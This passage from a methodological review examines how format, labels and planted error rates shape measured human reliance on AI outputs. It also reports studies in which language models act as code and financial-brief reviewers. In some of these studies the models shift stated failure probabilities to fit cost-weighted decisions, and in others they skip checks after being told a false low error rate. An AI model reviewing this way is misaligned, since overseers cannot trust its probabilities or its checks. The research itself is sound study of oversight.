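Scored against the collection's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% alone to 65.3% with the AI system, a statistically clear gain. On the 27 images that the panel considered clear, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance according to the main analysis. Most of the difference between these results comes from leaving out the doubtful images, since the gain on the same 27 images was also uncertain with the original labels. The labels also mattered. When the researchers kept all 50 images, the gain disappeared if they counted the doubtful ones as healthy, and shrank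 to a small gain that could be due to chance if they counted them as arthritic.

Over-reliance, as a share of all answers in the AI session, fell from 15.6% with the original labels to 7.8% with the panel's. A little over half of the fall came from leaving out the doubtful images, and the rest came from the five relabelled knees. On two of these five, the system's answer was "healthy", and the students overruled it in 51 of their 102 answers. Those 51 answers counted as false rejections under the original labels but as catches under the panel's. On the other three knees, answers that overruled the system were right under the original labels and wrong under the panel's.

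The panel's labels may not be better than the originals. Its members agreed poorly before their meeting, with a kappa of 0.18 on the full grading scale, and they tended to see more arthritis than the original labelers. Baltay and colleagues claim only that the conclusions depended on which experts supplied the ground truth. They also looked for signs that the system had learned the mistakes in the collection's labels, which would have hidden its errors, and found none in these 50 images.

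An experimenter who can't establish which labels are right can still score reviewers against both sets of labels and report the disputed cases separately. Most of the benefit these students got from seeing the system's answer came from the 23 images for which the panel could not determine the right answer. Measured against the original labels, their accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points on those images and by 2.5 points on the other 27.

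## How the format changes what reviewers do

A lender can test whether its officers review better with verdicts, probabilities or categories by giving several groups the same files and changing only the display. The loan-specialist experiment did this, with participants always answering "approve" or "refuse" whatever appeared beside the application. The lender can also keep the display fixed and ask some officers for a verdict and others for a probability. That experiment is harder to interpret because someone has to convert the answers to the same scale before comparing them.

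### One output, two questions

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, kept the output format fixed and varied the response format. They recruited paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each one short descriptions of 40 offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. Participants estimated the probability that the offender would be rearrested and also answered yes or no. They learned the true outcome for the first 14 offenders. For the other 26, they saw a statistical model's estimate, always as a probability. Berger and colleagues, who reused some of the data, report 531 participants.

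Participants who answered before seeing the model's estimate moved their probabilities substantially toward it, but they rarely switched a yes-or-no answer to the one it implied. They also reported revising their probabilities almost twice as often as their yes-or-no answers.

Some of this is arithmetic, because a probability can move a long way without crossing 50%. But participants also often predicted a re-arrest when they had put its chance well below 50%, so an experimenter can't work out the yes-or-no answers from the probabilities. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may be bad with percentages, or may give small chances too much weight when they act on them. Participants may also have felt that missing a re-arrest was worse than wrongly predicting one.

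In the loan example, B moved from 30% to 45%, which doesn't count as a switch at a 50% cut-off. But if B refuses anyone above 35%, B has switched from approving the applicant to refusing.

The output format may matter here too. In an earlier experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants saw a yes-or-no prediction and were more willing to change their answers to match it. Fogliato and colleagues think the display explains the difference, since their own participants saw only a probability and had to decide which answer it supported. That is plausible, but the two experiments also had different participants and cases.

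The choice of question also affects pooled results. Berger and colleagues found that people adopt correct advice in 34% of disagreements. They pooled ten datasets, including this one, from which they used only the yes-or-no answers. They therefore count a participant who moved from 20% to 45% because of the model, but still answered "no", as having kept their own answer.

### Comparing scores across the two questions

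Guo and colleagues put both kinds of answer on one payoff scale and found that people did better with probabilities than with yes or no. The size of that gap is hard to interpret, because someone can appear far more successful when answering with probabilities without knowing any more. About 42% of the offenders were rearrested, so someone who knew only that rate could answer "no" every time and be right 58% of the time. If they answered 42% every time instead, their Brier score would be 0.24, or 0.76 if we subtract it from 1 so that higher is better.

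A comparison within each question avoids this problem. On the probability question, people's final answers scored higher than the answers people gave without the model. On the yes-or-no question, the two sets of answers scored about the same. The model's estimate therefore improved people's beliefs about the offenders but did little for their yes-or-no predictions.

Guo and colleagues also warn against comparing raw performance, but their warning is about when people saw the estimate. One group saw it with the offender's description from the start, and the other answered before seeing it. Fogliato and colleagues expected that showing the estimate at the start would pull answers toward it, but the people who answered first ended up closer to the model's estimate. The two groups performed almost equally well.

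In the reanalysis, the baseline was the score from always following the model or always following the person, whichever was higher. It was slightly higher for the group that saw the estimate from the start, so the same raw score was a slightly worse result for them. People who answered before seeing the estimate lost less by relying on the model too much or too little, but slightly more by following it on the wrong cases.

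### When a label changes the estimate but not the decision

*What's Risk Got to Do With It* (McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap between estimates and decisions among people who do this work. Its 309 participants were mostly American probation officers, with some judges and magistrates. Each read about a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault, whom a risk assessment had labelled low, moderate, high or very high risk. Everyone saw a label, so the experiment varied the risk level, not the output format. Participants then said how likely the boy was to reoffend within a year and how likely they would be to order or recommend placing him away from home.

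Higher labels led to higher estimates of reoffending, and participants with higher estimates were more inclined to place the boy away from home. But the researchers found no significant direct relationship between the label and the placement decision. If they had asked only about placement, they might have concluded that the label had no effect.

The researchers assigned the labels at random but not the estimates, so people who gave high estimates may have favoured placement for other reasons. They also excluded 221 people who failed questions checking that they had read the case properly. People who saw the "very high" label failed or skipped the question about risk more often than others, so those who remained in that group may have been unusual.

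### Probabilities against written explanations

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the output format. In their main comparison, people worked on visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to five groups of 20. One group worked without AI, and the other four each saw the AI's answer in a different format: alone, with a written explanation, with a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced it, or with the probabilities the AI gave to all the options. Each person worked on ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them.

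They then ran a similar study with 80 people and logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was again right on six out of every ten questions. The table compares two of the displays used in both studies, the probabilities and the AI's own explanations.

| Task and display | Followed correct AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
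| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Visual puzzles, AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Law school questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Law school questions, AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In the puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 30 of the AI's 80 wrong answers, and people who read explanations corrected 13. The differences in corrections across the four AI displays could still be due to chance (p = 0.055), because each group had only 20 people and four answers from one person are less informative than four answers from different people. The differences in how often people followed correct answers could also be due to chance (p = 0.21).

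The model changed along with the display. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and explanations for one group, while DCNet supplied the answers and probabilities for the other. The researchers chose puzzles so that both models were right 60% of the time, but this didn't make their mistakes equally easy to notice. If DCNet's wrong answers looked stranger than Claude's, people would have corrected more of them whatever the display.

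"Corrected" means that the person rejected the wrong answer and chose the right one. Someone who noticed that the AI's panel was wrong but picked another wrong panel doesn't count as having corrected it. The catch rate includes every rejection of a wrong output, so it must be at least as high as the figures in the table. The two measures are identical when there are only two options, as with the lender's verdicts, but they differ when there are more, so Cohen and colleagues' 37.5% isn't directly comparable with B's 60%.

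The law school study is better controlled, because ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, explanations and probabilities. Its results reversed the ranking. People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and were the only group to outperform ChatGPT-5's own 60%. People who saw probabilities followed fewer correct answers than people who saw the answer alone (62.5%). People who read explanations by human experts did less well than those who read ChatGPT-5's, following 68.3% of correct answers and correcting 36.2% of wrong ones.

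The advantage in accuracy is statistically clear. The evidence on corrections is harder to judge because the paper gives the same test statistic for both, and one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

A reader can check an argument about a law school question line by line against the text. An explanation of a visual puzzle has to describe the shapes in words, and readers may not notice when a fluent description gives the wrong pattern. This difference might explain the reversal, but the two studies also used different AI models and participants, so it remains a guess. The lender shouldn't assume that a display that works for payslips will also work for property photographs.

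Another of their experiments separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed with the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 with the explanation, even though accuracy had not improved.

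People also didn't use all the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a rule that used the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and the participant's answer otherwise. The rule would have been right on 69.5% of the puzzles, nine percentage points more than the participants who saw the same probabilities. The researchers devised it after collecting the answers, so it still needs a test on new people.

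### Marking doubt word by word

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether people review an answer better when they can see which parts are doubtful. They recruited 192 American graduates who didn't work in medicine and gave each one eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Four of the answers were wrong. All participants saw the same answer text and had to make a binary decision, so only the output format varied.

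One group saw the answer with no indication of the model's uncertainty. A second saw a single score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. The fourth saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red, darker where the model had been less certain. The last two columns give d′ and c, calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreement | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
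|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| For the whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| For each step | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| For each word | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | 0.69 |

Shading the words raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. Participants accepted more of both the correct and the wrong answers, and their accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 65.7% without shading. Shading mostly changed the criterion. A second analysis in the paper gives slightly different acceptance rates, and with those rates d′ is almost the same for the two groups (0.99 without shading and 0.97 with it).

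Half of the answers were wrong, so if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best criterion is 0. All four groups were too reluctant to reject, and the shading made this worse. If the model had been right nine times out of ten, the same shift might have raised accuracy, and the researchers could have reported it as a success.

The drop in d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, looks larger with a single score for the whole answer, but the researchers found no significant evidence that any display changed d′. With eight questions per person, the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

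The displays also differed in content. The shading came from the probability the model gave each word as it wrote. For the other two displays, the researchers prompted the model to state its uncertainty. The two measures can differ, since a model may give a word a low probability only because several synonyms would have fitted. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own method and that using one method for all of them would be unrealistic. Their approach is reasonable for comparing products a hospital could buy, but it means the experiment can't separate the effect of finer detail from the effect of different information.

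People who saw a score for each step agreed with the model about as often as people who saw none, but they checked less. They followed links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own answers. The paper's estimates of how often people followed links vary between analyses, so the direction of that difference is more reliable than its size. A lender that recorded only final verdicts wouldn't learn that a new screen had led its officers to stop opening payslips.

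### Effects that outlast the display

The experiments so far measured how people used the output while they could see it. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested what people had learned from the output after it was removed. Three hundred people with no medical training estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images, learning the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 100, seeing an AI system's output after each one, and finally took a test with no feedback and no AI.

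The system was about 94% accurate, and three groups of 100 saw its output in different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast". Everyone answered with a probability, so only the output format varied. Participants saw the output after each answer, so they could not agree with it or override it.

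Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, the average squared gap between the probabilities they gave and how often the cells were blasts, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041. The other two groups' error stayed about the same. In all three groups, almost half of the first answers were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher, which was far too certain for people who were right about 70% of the time. The cautious display made people's answers less extreme, but they didn't learn which cells they should be less sure about.

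Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in every group, with no clear difference between the displays. If the participants had answered only "blast" or "non-blast", the researchers would have missed the effect and concluded that the three displays worked equally well.

For example, suppose one of the lender's officers is right about 70% of applicants. If the officer always answers 10% or 90%, the average Brier score is 0.25. If the officer learns to answer 30% or 70% on the same applicants, the score improves to 0.21. Every verdict stays the same with a cut-off at 50%, so the improvement matters only if the lender uses the percentages themselves.

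The result also affects the design of other experiments. When the same reviewers work through several displays in turn, as the loan specialists did, a display may still influence their answers after it is gone. Randomising the order spreads such effects across the conditions but doesn't remove them.

### Language models as reviewers

Reviewers who must give both a probability and a decision might decide first and then choose a probability to fit. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) has data on this from four language models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but none from people. The models reviewed 720 patches (proposed changes to a program's code), half of which had failed an automated test. In the main comparison, the models stated the probability that each patch would fail and then accepted or rejected it.

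The researchers kept the patch and the evidence the same but changed the instructions about how bad each mistake was. One version treated accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one as equally bad, so the model should reject a patch if its chance of failing was at least 50%. The other treated accepting a bad patch as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, which lowers the cut-off to 1 in 11, or about 9%. Only the decision should change, because the severity of a failure doesn't affect how likely the patch is to fail.

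The stated probabilities also changed, by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Much of this was ordinary inconsistency, since the answers moved by 5 to 15 points even when the researchers repeated identical prompts in a smaller set of cases. Changing the costs added another 2 to 7 points, an increase that is clear for three of the models and uncertain for DeepSeek.

Three of the four models gave lower probabilities of failure, on average, when failure was weighted more heavily. This can defeat the purpose of the stricter cut-off. A patch given a 20% chance of failing should be rejected under the 9% cut-off, but it passes if the model lowers its estimate to 5%. Under the ten-to-one weighting, all four models' decisions led to greater losses than rejecting every patch would have. When the researchers applied the 9% cut-off to the probabilities the models had given under equal weighting,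 losses fell for every model, mainly because this rejected nearly every patch.

When the prompt contained the 9% cut-off and the other evidence favoured the patch, Mistral's model gave exactly 9% as its probability in 37 of 80 cases, and rejected the patch each time. It may have copied the number, or the rejection may have come first, with the probability produced to justify it. The researchers can't tell which. In another 48 calls to each model, they asked for the decision before the probability, but the paper reports no result for that order, so its effect is still unknown, even for language models.

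*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gives clearer evidence about response format, again with language models as the reviewers. It compared prompts that asked only for a verdict on a program with prompts that also asked for an explanation. On one set of programming problems, asking for an explanation reduced the number of faulty programs that GPT-4o accepted from 19 to 0, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. On a second set, wrong acceptances fell from 4 to 0 and wrong rejections rose from 43 to 120.

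On the first set, that is 14 extra false rejections for each additional error caught. Asking for explanations would be worthwhile only if accepting a faulty program were more than 14 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. A loan officer who has to justify each answer in writing might also reject more often, but neither paper tested people.

### Telling behaviour from scoring

A reliable difference between groups is a difference in behaviour if every group answers the same question and the experimenter scores the answers in the same way. When the questions differ, some or all of the difference may come from the scoring.

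Suppose 100 officers each put an applicant's risk of default at 30%. The lender then shows them the system's estimate of 70%, and they all move to 45%, as B did. Fifty officers report the percentage, which gives an average weight of advice of 0.375. The other fifty answer "approve" or "refuse". If 20 of these refuse anyone at 40% or above and the other 30 refuse only at 50% or above, the switch rate is 40%. If the lender then tells all officers to refuse at 40% or above, those 30 also refuse the applicant and the switch rate rises to 100%, though none of them trusts the system any more than before.

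To look for these personal cut-offs, the lender can ask both questions on every file and find the percentage that best separates each officer's approvals from their refusals. If one cut-off per officer reproduces nearly all the verdicts, the two questions measure the same judgment on different scales. Guo and colleagues concluded that no fixed rule of this kind connected the two answers in the re-arrest experiment, so scoring alone did not explain the difference there.

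But every participant in that experiment answered both questions, so it can't show how they would have answered yes or no if nobody had asked for a percentage. Having just written "35%" may make a person hesitate before predicting a re-arrest. To test for this effect, the lender would need another group that gives only verdicts. Kudum and colleagues could ask the same model all of these questions about the same patch because each call started with no memory of the last. Officers remember the files, so the lender would have to use different officers for each version. If its staff will only approve or refuse at work, the group that gives only verdicts is the best guide to what they will do.

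## How the number and kind of planted errors shape the result

B rejected 12 of the 20 wrong verdicts in the loan example, a catch rate of 60%. With only 20 wrong verdicts, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 36% to 81%. The estimate would be even less precise if the lender relied on natural errors. If the system is wrong on one verdict in a hundred, a set of 100 files has a better than one in three chance of containing no wrong verdicts, and the lender would need about 2,000 files to collect 20. At five minutes per file, each reviewer would spend 167 hours on them. An experimenter can instead plant 20 errors in 100 files, which each reviewer could finish in about a day.

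Reviewers in such an experiment encounter wrong outputs far more often than they would at work. The higher error rate changes some of the measures even if reviewers behave as they normally would, and it may also change their behavior.

### One reviewer at two error rates

Suppose B next reviews 1,000 files, only ten of which have wrong verdicts, and still rejects 60% of the wrong verdicts and 2.5% of the correct ones.

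| | 100 files, 20% wrong | 1,000 files, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 12 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts rejected | 2 of 80 | about 25 of 990 |
| Agreement rate | 86% | 97% |
| Share of B's rejections that are justified | 86% | 20% |
| B's accuracy | 90% | 97% |
| Accuracy of accepting everything | 80% | 99% |

B's agreement rate rises by 11 points, even though B has become neither more trusting nor less skilled. Most of B's rejections are now mistakes, because there are 990 correct verdicts that B could wrongly reject. B scored ten points higher than a policy of accepting everything in the test, but scores two points lower than that policy here. At this error rate, B's reviewing reduces the lender's losses only if a missed error is more than four times as harmful as a false rejection.

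A and B would also no longer tie if only 1% of verdicts were wrong. A's agreement rate would then be 90%, so the two matched at 86% only because 20% of verdicts were wrong.

Planting many errors also leaves fewer correct outputs for measuring the false rejection rate, which matters a great deal when errors are rare in practice. B rejected 2 of 80 correct verdicts, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 8.7%. Over 990 correct verdicts, that range means 3 to 86 false rejections. Even if the catch rate is exactly 60%, the justified share of B's rejections could be anywhere from 6% to 67%. To predict how B will perform in ordinary work, a lender needs many correct verdicts in the task as well as many wrong ones.

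### When the thing to find is rare

The calculation assumed that B reviews the same way at both error rates. Research on visual search gives reason to doubt this. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, and they were much quicker to decide nothing was there. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

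Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches with a target in 1% to 30% of displays and searches with a target in 40% to 60%. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The average may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

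If the rise in misses from 7% to 30% came entirely from a stricter criterion, the same shift in B would leave d′ at 2.21 but lower the catch rate from 60% to 24% and the false rejection rate from 2.5% to 0.2%. In the 1,000 files, B would then catch two or three of the ten errors and reject about two correct verdicts, for an agreement rate of 99.6%.

This may still be reasonable reviewing, since B would make about nine mistakes in 1,000 files, compared with 29 under the old criterion. If misses and false alarms cost the same and there are 99 correct verdicts for every wrong one, the formula puts the best criterion at 2.08, and B moves closer to it, from 0.85 to 1.80. But if the lender hired B because missed errors are very costly, it will get fewer than half the catches it would expect from the test with 20 planted errors.

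Experience doesn't seem to protect people from missing rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed clinicians the same mammograms of cancers in a laboratory set, where half of the cases had cancer, and in the clinic, where 1% did. The clinicians missed cancers in the clinic that they found in the laboratory. The settings differed in other ways, but the researchers doubt that motivation explains the result, since clinicians had more reason to try hard when the patients seemed real.

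Reviewers may miss some planted errors only because they pressed the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people who rarely see a target fall into answering quickly, and that they correct many of the resulting misses when allowed to. A review screen with an "undo" button might therefore give a higher catch rate than one without.

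Adding reviewers helps only if each of them is good enough. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling several people's labels usually reduced both misses and false alarms. But in one of its studies, adding people did not lower the miss rate when only 10% of items were targets, because individuals were missing more than half of the targets. If three reviewers each independently catch 60% of errors, their majority vote will catch 65%, but if each catches 40%, it will catch only 35%.

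Reviewing a loan file differs somewhat from visual search, however, and feedback may change even the direction of the effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every display whether they had been right. They also describe classification experiments without feedback that showed the opposite effect, with people putting more borderline items into a category as it became rarer. In experiments on identifying immature blood cells, rarity made people stricter when they received feedback and had no significant effect when they didn't. Loan officers seldom learn straight away whether they were right to accept a verdict, so an experimenter who gives feedback after every answer could produce a stronger effect than the lender would see in practice.

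Practice rounds matter for the same reason. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which a short block with many targets and feedback made people more willing to report targets in later blocks where targets were rare. If the lender trains its officers on files full of planted errors, the practice may raise their catch rate in the scored round without improving their ability to recognise an error.

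### Rare cancers and an unreliable aid

People in the experiments above searched without an automated system, but *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) added one. Across four experiments, 152 people without medical training each looked at 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. A simulated detection aid flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so it was right 67% of the time. Participants were more likely to miss a cancer if the aid had not flagged it, especially if the aid displayed "absent" or "not likely" instead of no message.

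Cancers were rare in these experiments, but the aid gave a wrong output for one image in three. Its mistakes were much less common among the images it had not flagged, where ten of 190 (about 5%) contained a cancer. Those ten are the closest match to a lender's rare wrong approvals, since a reviewer who treats an unflagged image as cancer-free is nearly always right. But Patterson and Kunar did not vary how common cancers were or how often the aid failed, so their experiments can't show whether people catch fewer of an aid's errors when it makes fewer of them.

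Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people who searched an image before seeing the computer aid's marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw both at once, and they did not raise more false alarms.

### What reviewers are told about the error rate

Reviewers act on the error rate they expect, which may differ from the real one. This expectation can come from instructions or from experience, and *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* cites evidence that the two sources affect search differently.

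General warnings have had mixed results. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told some participants that a detection aid could cause them to miss cancers. A mild warning had no effect. When half of the images contained a target, a stronger warning with an instruction to ignore the aid reduced both false alarms and the misses that followed a wrong cue. When only 10% did, it still reduced false alarms but not misses. An experimenter who tested the warning only at the higher rate would have recommended it for catching cancers in screening, where cancers are rare and it might not have worked.

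A reviewer who knows the error rate may also have a good reason to check less when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later work. In the paper's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes. Further checking saves time only while the share of files with an undiscovered error is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

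If 20% of files contain an error, this reviewer spends about 16 minutes on each file and catches 96% of the errors. If only 1% do, the reviewer spends under a minute per file and catches 15%. The reviewer can find errors just as quickly in both cases, but has less reason to look when they are rare. Real reviewers don't know these numbers so precisely, and the model assumes that a file contains at most one error.

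Lijo tested part of the model using a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, for the reviewers instead of people. Each reviewer received a brief with nine financial figures about three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up the original figures one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine lines (27 minutes) was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

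When Lijo gave the true error rate, the reviewers mostly checked everything or nothing. At a 2% error rate, three in four made no lookups, while at 10% and above, all of them checked every line. The model had predicted that checking would increase gradually.

Lijo then used 40 briefs, 12 of them with an error, and changed what the reviewer heard about them.

| Stated error rate | Reviews with no lookups | Errors missed |
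|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 12 |
| 3% (false) | 29 of 40 | 9 of 12 |
| 3%, with an instruction to treat such claims as unverified | at least 26 of 40 | 7 of 12 |

The false figure lowered the catch rate from 100% to 25%, and a wrong number went out in 22.5% of briefs. Whenever a reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the number. The reviewers therefore missed errors because they didn't look, and more training in recognising errors would not have helped. At a 3% error rate, checking nothing was also better under their instructions than a full check, since the expected loss was 18 minutes and a full check took 27. A single lookup would have been slightly better than either, because it took three minutes and caught about a third of the errors when Lijo allowed reviewers only one. In the third group, 26 reviewers called the 3% figure unverified and then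 checked nothing.

The experiment used one model, whose prompt spelled out the costs, and Lijo states that the results are not direct evidence about people. The experiment also can't show how well reviewers catch genuinely rare errors, because the truthful condition had no wrong briefs at 2% and only one at 5%.

The lender still has to decide what to tell its officers about the system's error rate. If it says the system is 99% accurate and then plants errors in a fifth of the files, it measures how officers behave when misled. If it tells them the true error rate of 20%, it measures a level of care that they will have little reason to keep up at work. Either choice is defensible, but a catch rate is hard to interpret unless the experiment's report gives both the stated and the actual error rate.

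### A system that gets worse during the test

An experimenter can also change the error rate partway through without telling anyone. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study that did this, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, 13 November 2026). In Neely's account, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system while the researchers lowered its accuracy from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

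The physicians weren't simply copying the system, since accepting every answer would have scored 90% at the start and 0% at the end. In the last block, every correct diagnosis required rejecting a wrong output, so they caught at least 58% of the errors there, close to B's rate. Guessing would have scored 50% if the question had only two possible answers. The researchers also mismatched the audio and visual cues in that block, so the drop can't be attributed to the system's error rate alone.

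Only 12.5% of physicians mentioned unprompted that the system had deteriorated, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. Catch rates don't measure whether reviewers notice such a decline. A loan officer might overrule a dozen wrong verdicts but never report that something is wrong with the software, so everyone else keeps using it.

One group of physicians had to form their own view before seeing the system's answer. They did no better overall, and in the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. Kunar's participants benefited from working in a similar order, but they were searching for a visible mass with an aid that was often right. Forming a view first may help less when reviewers find the task hard without help.

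Neely notes that 38% of the physicians were still in training, that the task covered a single diagnostic skill, and that few systems fail so abruptly. The researchers call their results initial evidence. A system's decline from 99% to 97% would probably be harder to notice, and testing this would require far more cases.

### Planted and natural errors

Errors that an experimenter plants may be easier to find than those a system makes by itself. Some of Lijo's planted errors were much easier to find than others. Reviewers with a fixed number of lookups caught 89% of the errors that used another company's figure, which left the same number in the brief twice, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. The same reviewers would have had a different catch rate with a different mix of errors. Lijo planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the model that wrote the drafts made no mistakes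 of its own in 140 briefs.

Natural errors can also be harder to catch because they tend to occur in difficult cases. Suppose half of the lender's files are easy and half are hard. The system is wrong on 1% of the easy files and 19% of the hard ones, and B catches 80% of the errors in easy files and 40% of those in hard ones. If the experimenter spreads planted errors evenly over the files, B catches 60% of them. But 19 out of 20 natural errors are in hard files, so B catches only 42% of the natural errors.

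For this problem, Ghanem (2026) proposes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on independently planted errors. For B, this ratio is 58 ÷ 40, or 1.45. A ratio of 1 would mean that planted errors are a fair substitute for the system's own, and a higher ratio means that the reviewer and the system tend to fail on the same cases. Ghanem designed the ratio for AI models that write and check software, but the lender could calculate it for its officers if it had enough known natural errors.

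The lender could collect natural errors from past files and include more of them than would normally occur, so that there are enough to count. Mishra and colleagues did this when they selected used-car listings so that a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. However, the lender could pick out only the errors that someone had already discovered. To include the ones that everyone overlooked, it would need experts to check a random sample of old files from scratch.

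The frequency of each kind of error may matter too. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports on a game whose players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Even so, a lender that tests its officers with 20 forged payslips should not assume that they would notice the one file in which the system has confused two applicants with the same name.

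### Scripted and real systems

Some experimenters plant errors in the output of a working system, while others write all of the output themselves. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis surveyed, seven simulated the AI and 15 used an actual one. Experimenters who script the output can set the error rate exactly and show every participant the same mistakes. They can also show two groups the same output and change only what they tell each group about it.

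But a script may not reproduce the pattern of a real system's mistakes. In Kunar and Watson's first experiment, the false alarms were red boxes at random places on healthy mammograms. A real detector is more likely to mark something that resembles a cancer, which a reviewer would find harder to dismiss. A scripted credit system that is wrong on 20 randomly chosen files has the same weakness. Its errors fall on easy and hard files alike, while the natural errors of the lender's system were nearly all in hard files. Using a real system's output avoids this problem.

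### How many clean audits bound a rare error rate

The lender can't use a task with planted errors to measure how often its system is wrong, because the experimenter chose how many errors the task contains. To estimate the system's error rate, the lender has to draw files at random from ordinary work and check each one thoroughly. Even if it finds no errors, the true rate could be above zero.

When a share *q* of all verdicts is wrong, the chance of finding none in *k* independent audits is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives the highest error rate that the lender can't rule out with 95% confidence:

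highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*) ≈ 3/*k*

| Audits, all clean | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Lijo's 140 clean briefs give an upper bound of 2.1%, which is below the 4.5% at which a full check became worthwhile, so a user with those costs could have skipped the review. Lijo admits that treating the briefs as independent is generous, because they came from only 20 sets of company filings.

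If the lender finds one wrong verdict in 300 files, the bound rises from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The lender would then need to audit about 470 files in total, with no further errors, to bring the bound back to 1%. The formula also holds only if the auditor finds every error. An auditor who catches only 60% of errors, as B does with planted ones, could pass 300 files as clean when the true rate was nearly 1.7%.

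To bound the errors that reach applicants, the lender has to audit B's final decisions. Auditing the system's verdicts bounds only the system's error rate, and B's false rejections add mistakes that were not in those verdicts. In the 1,000 files with ten wrong verdicts, B's final decisions contained about 29 mistakes, four that B missed and 25 that B introduced.

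## Who reviews, and what is at stake for them

The calculations so far assume that B is one of the lender's own loan officers. Because working loan officers are scarce and expensive, many experimenters recruit other people instead, often through crowdsourcing sites that offer short paid tasks. If these recruits catch 40% of the planted errors, the lender's officers might catch more because they know what a forged payslip looks like, or fewer because they have other files waiting and a manager who tracks how many they finish.

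### What a stand-in may lack

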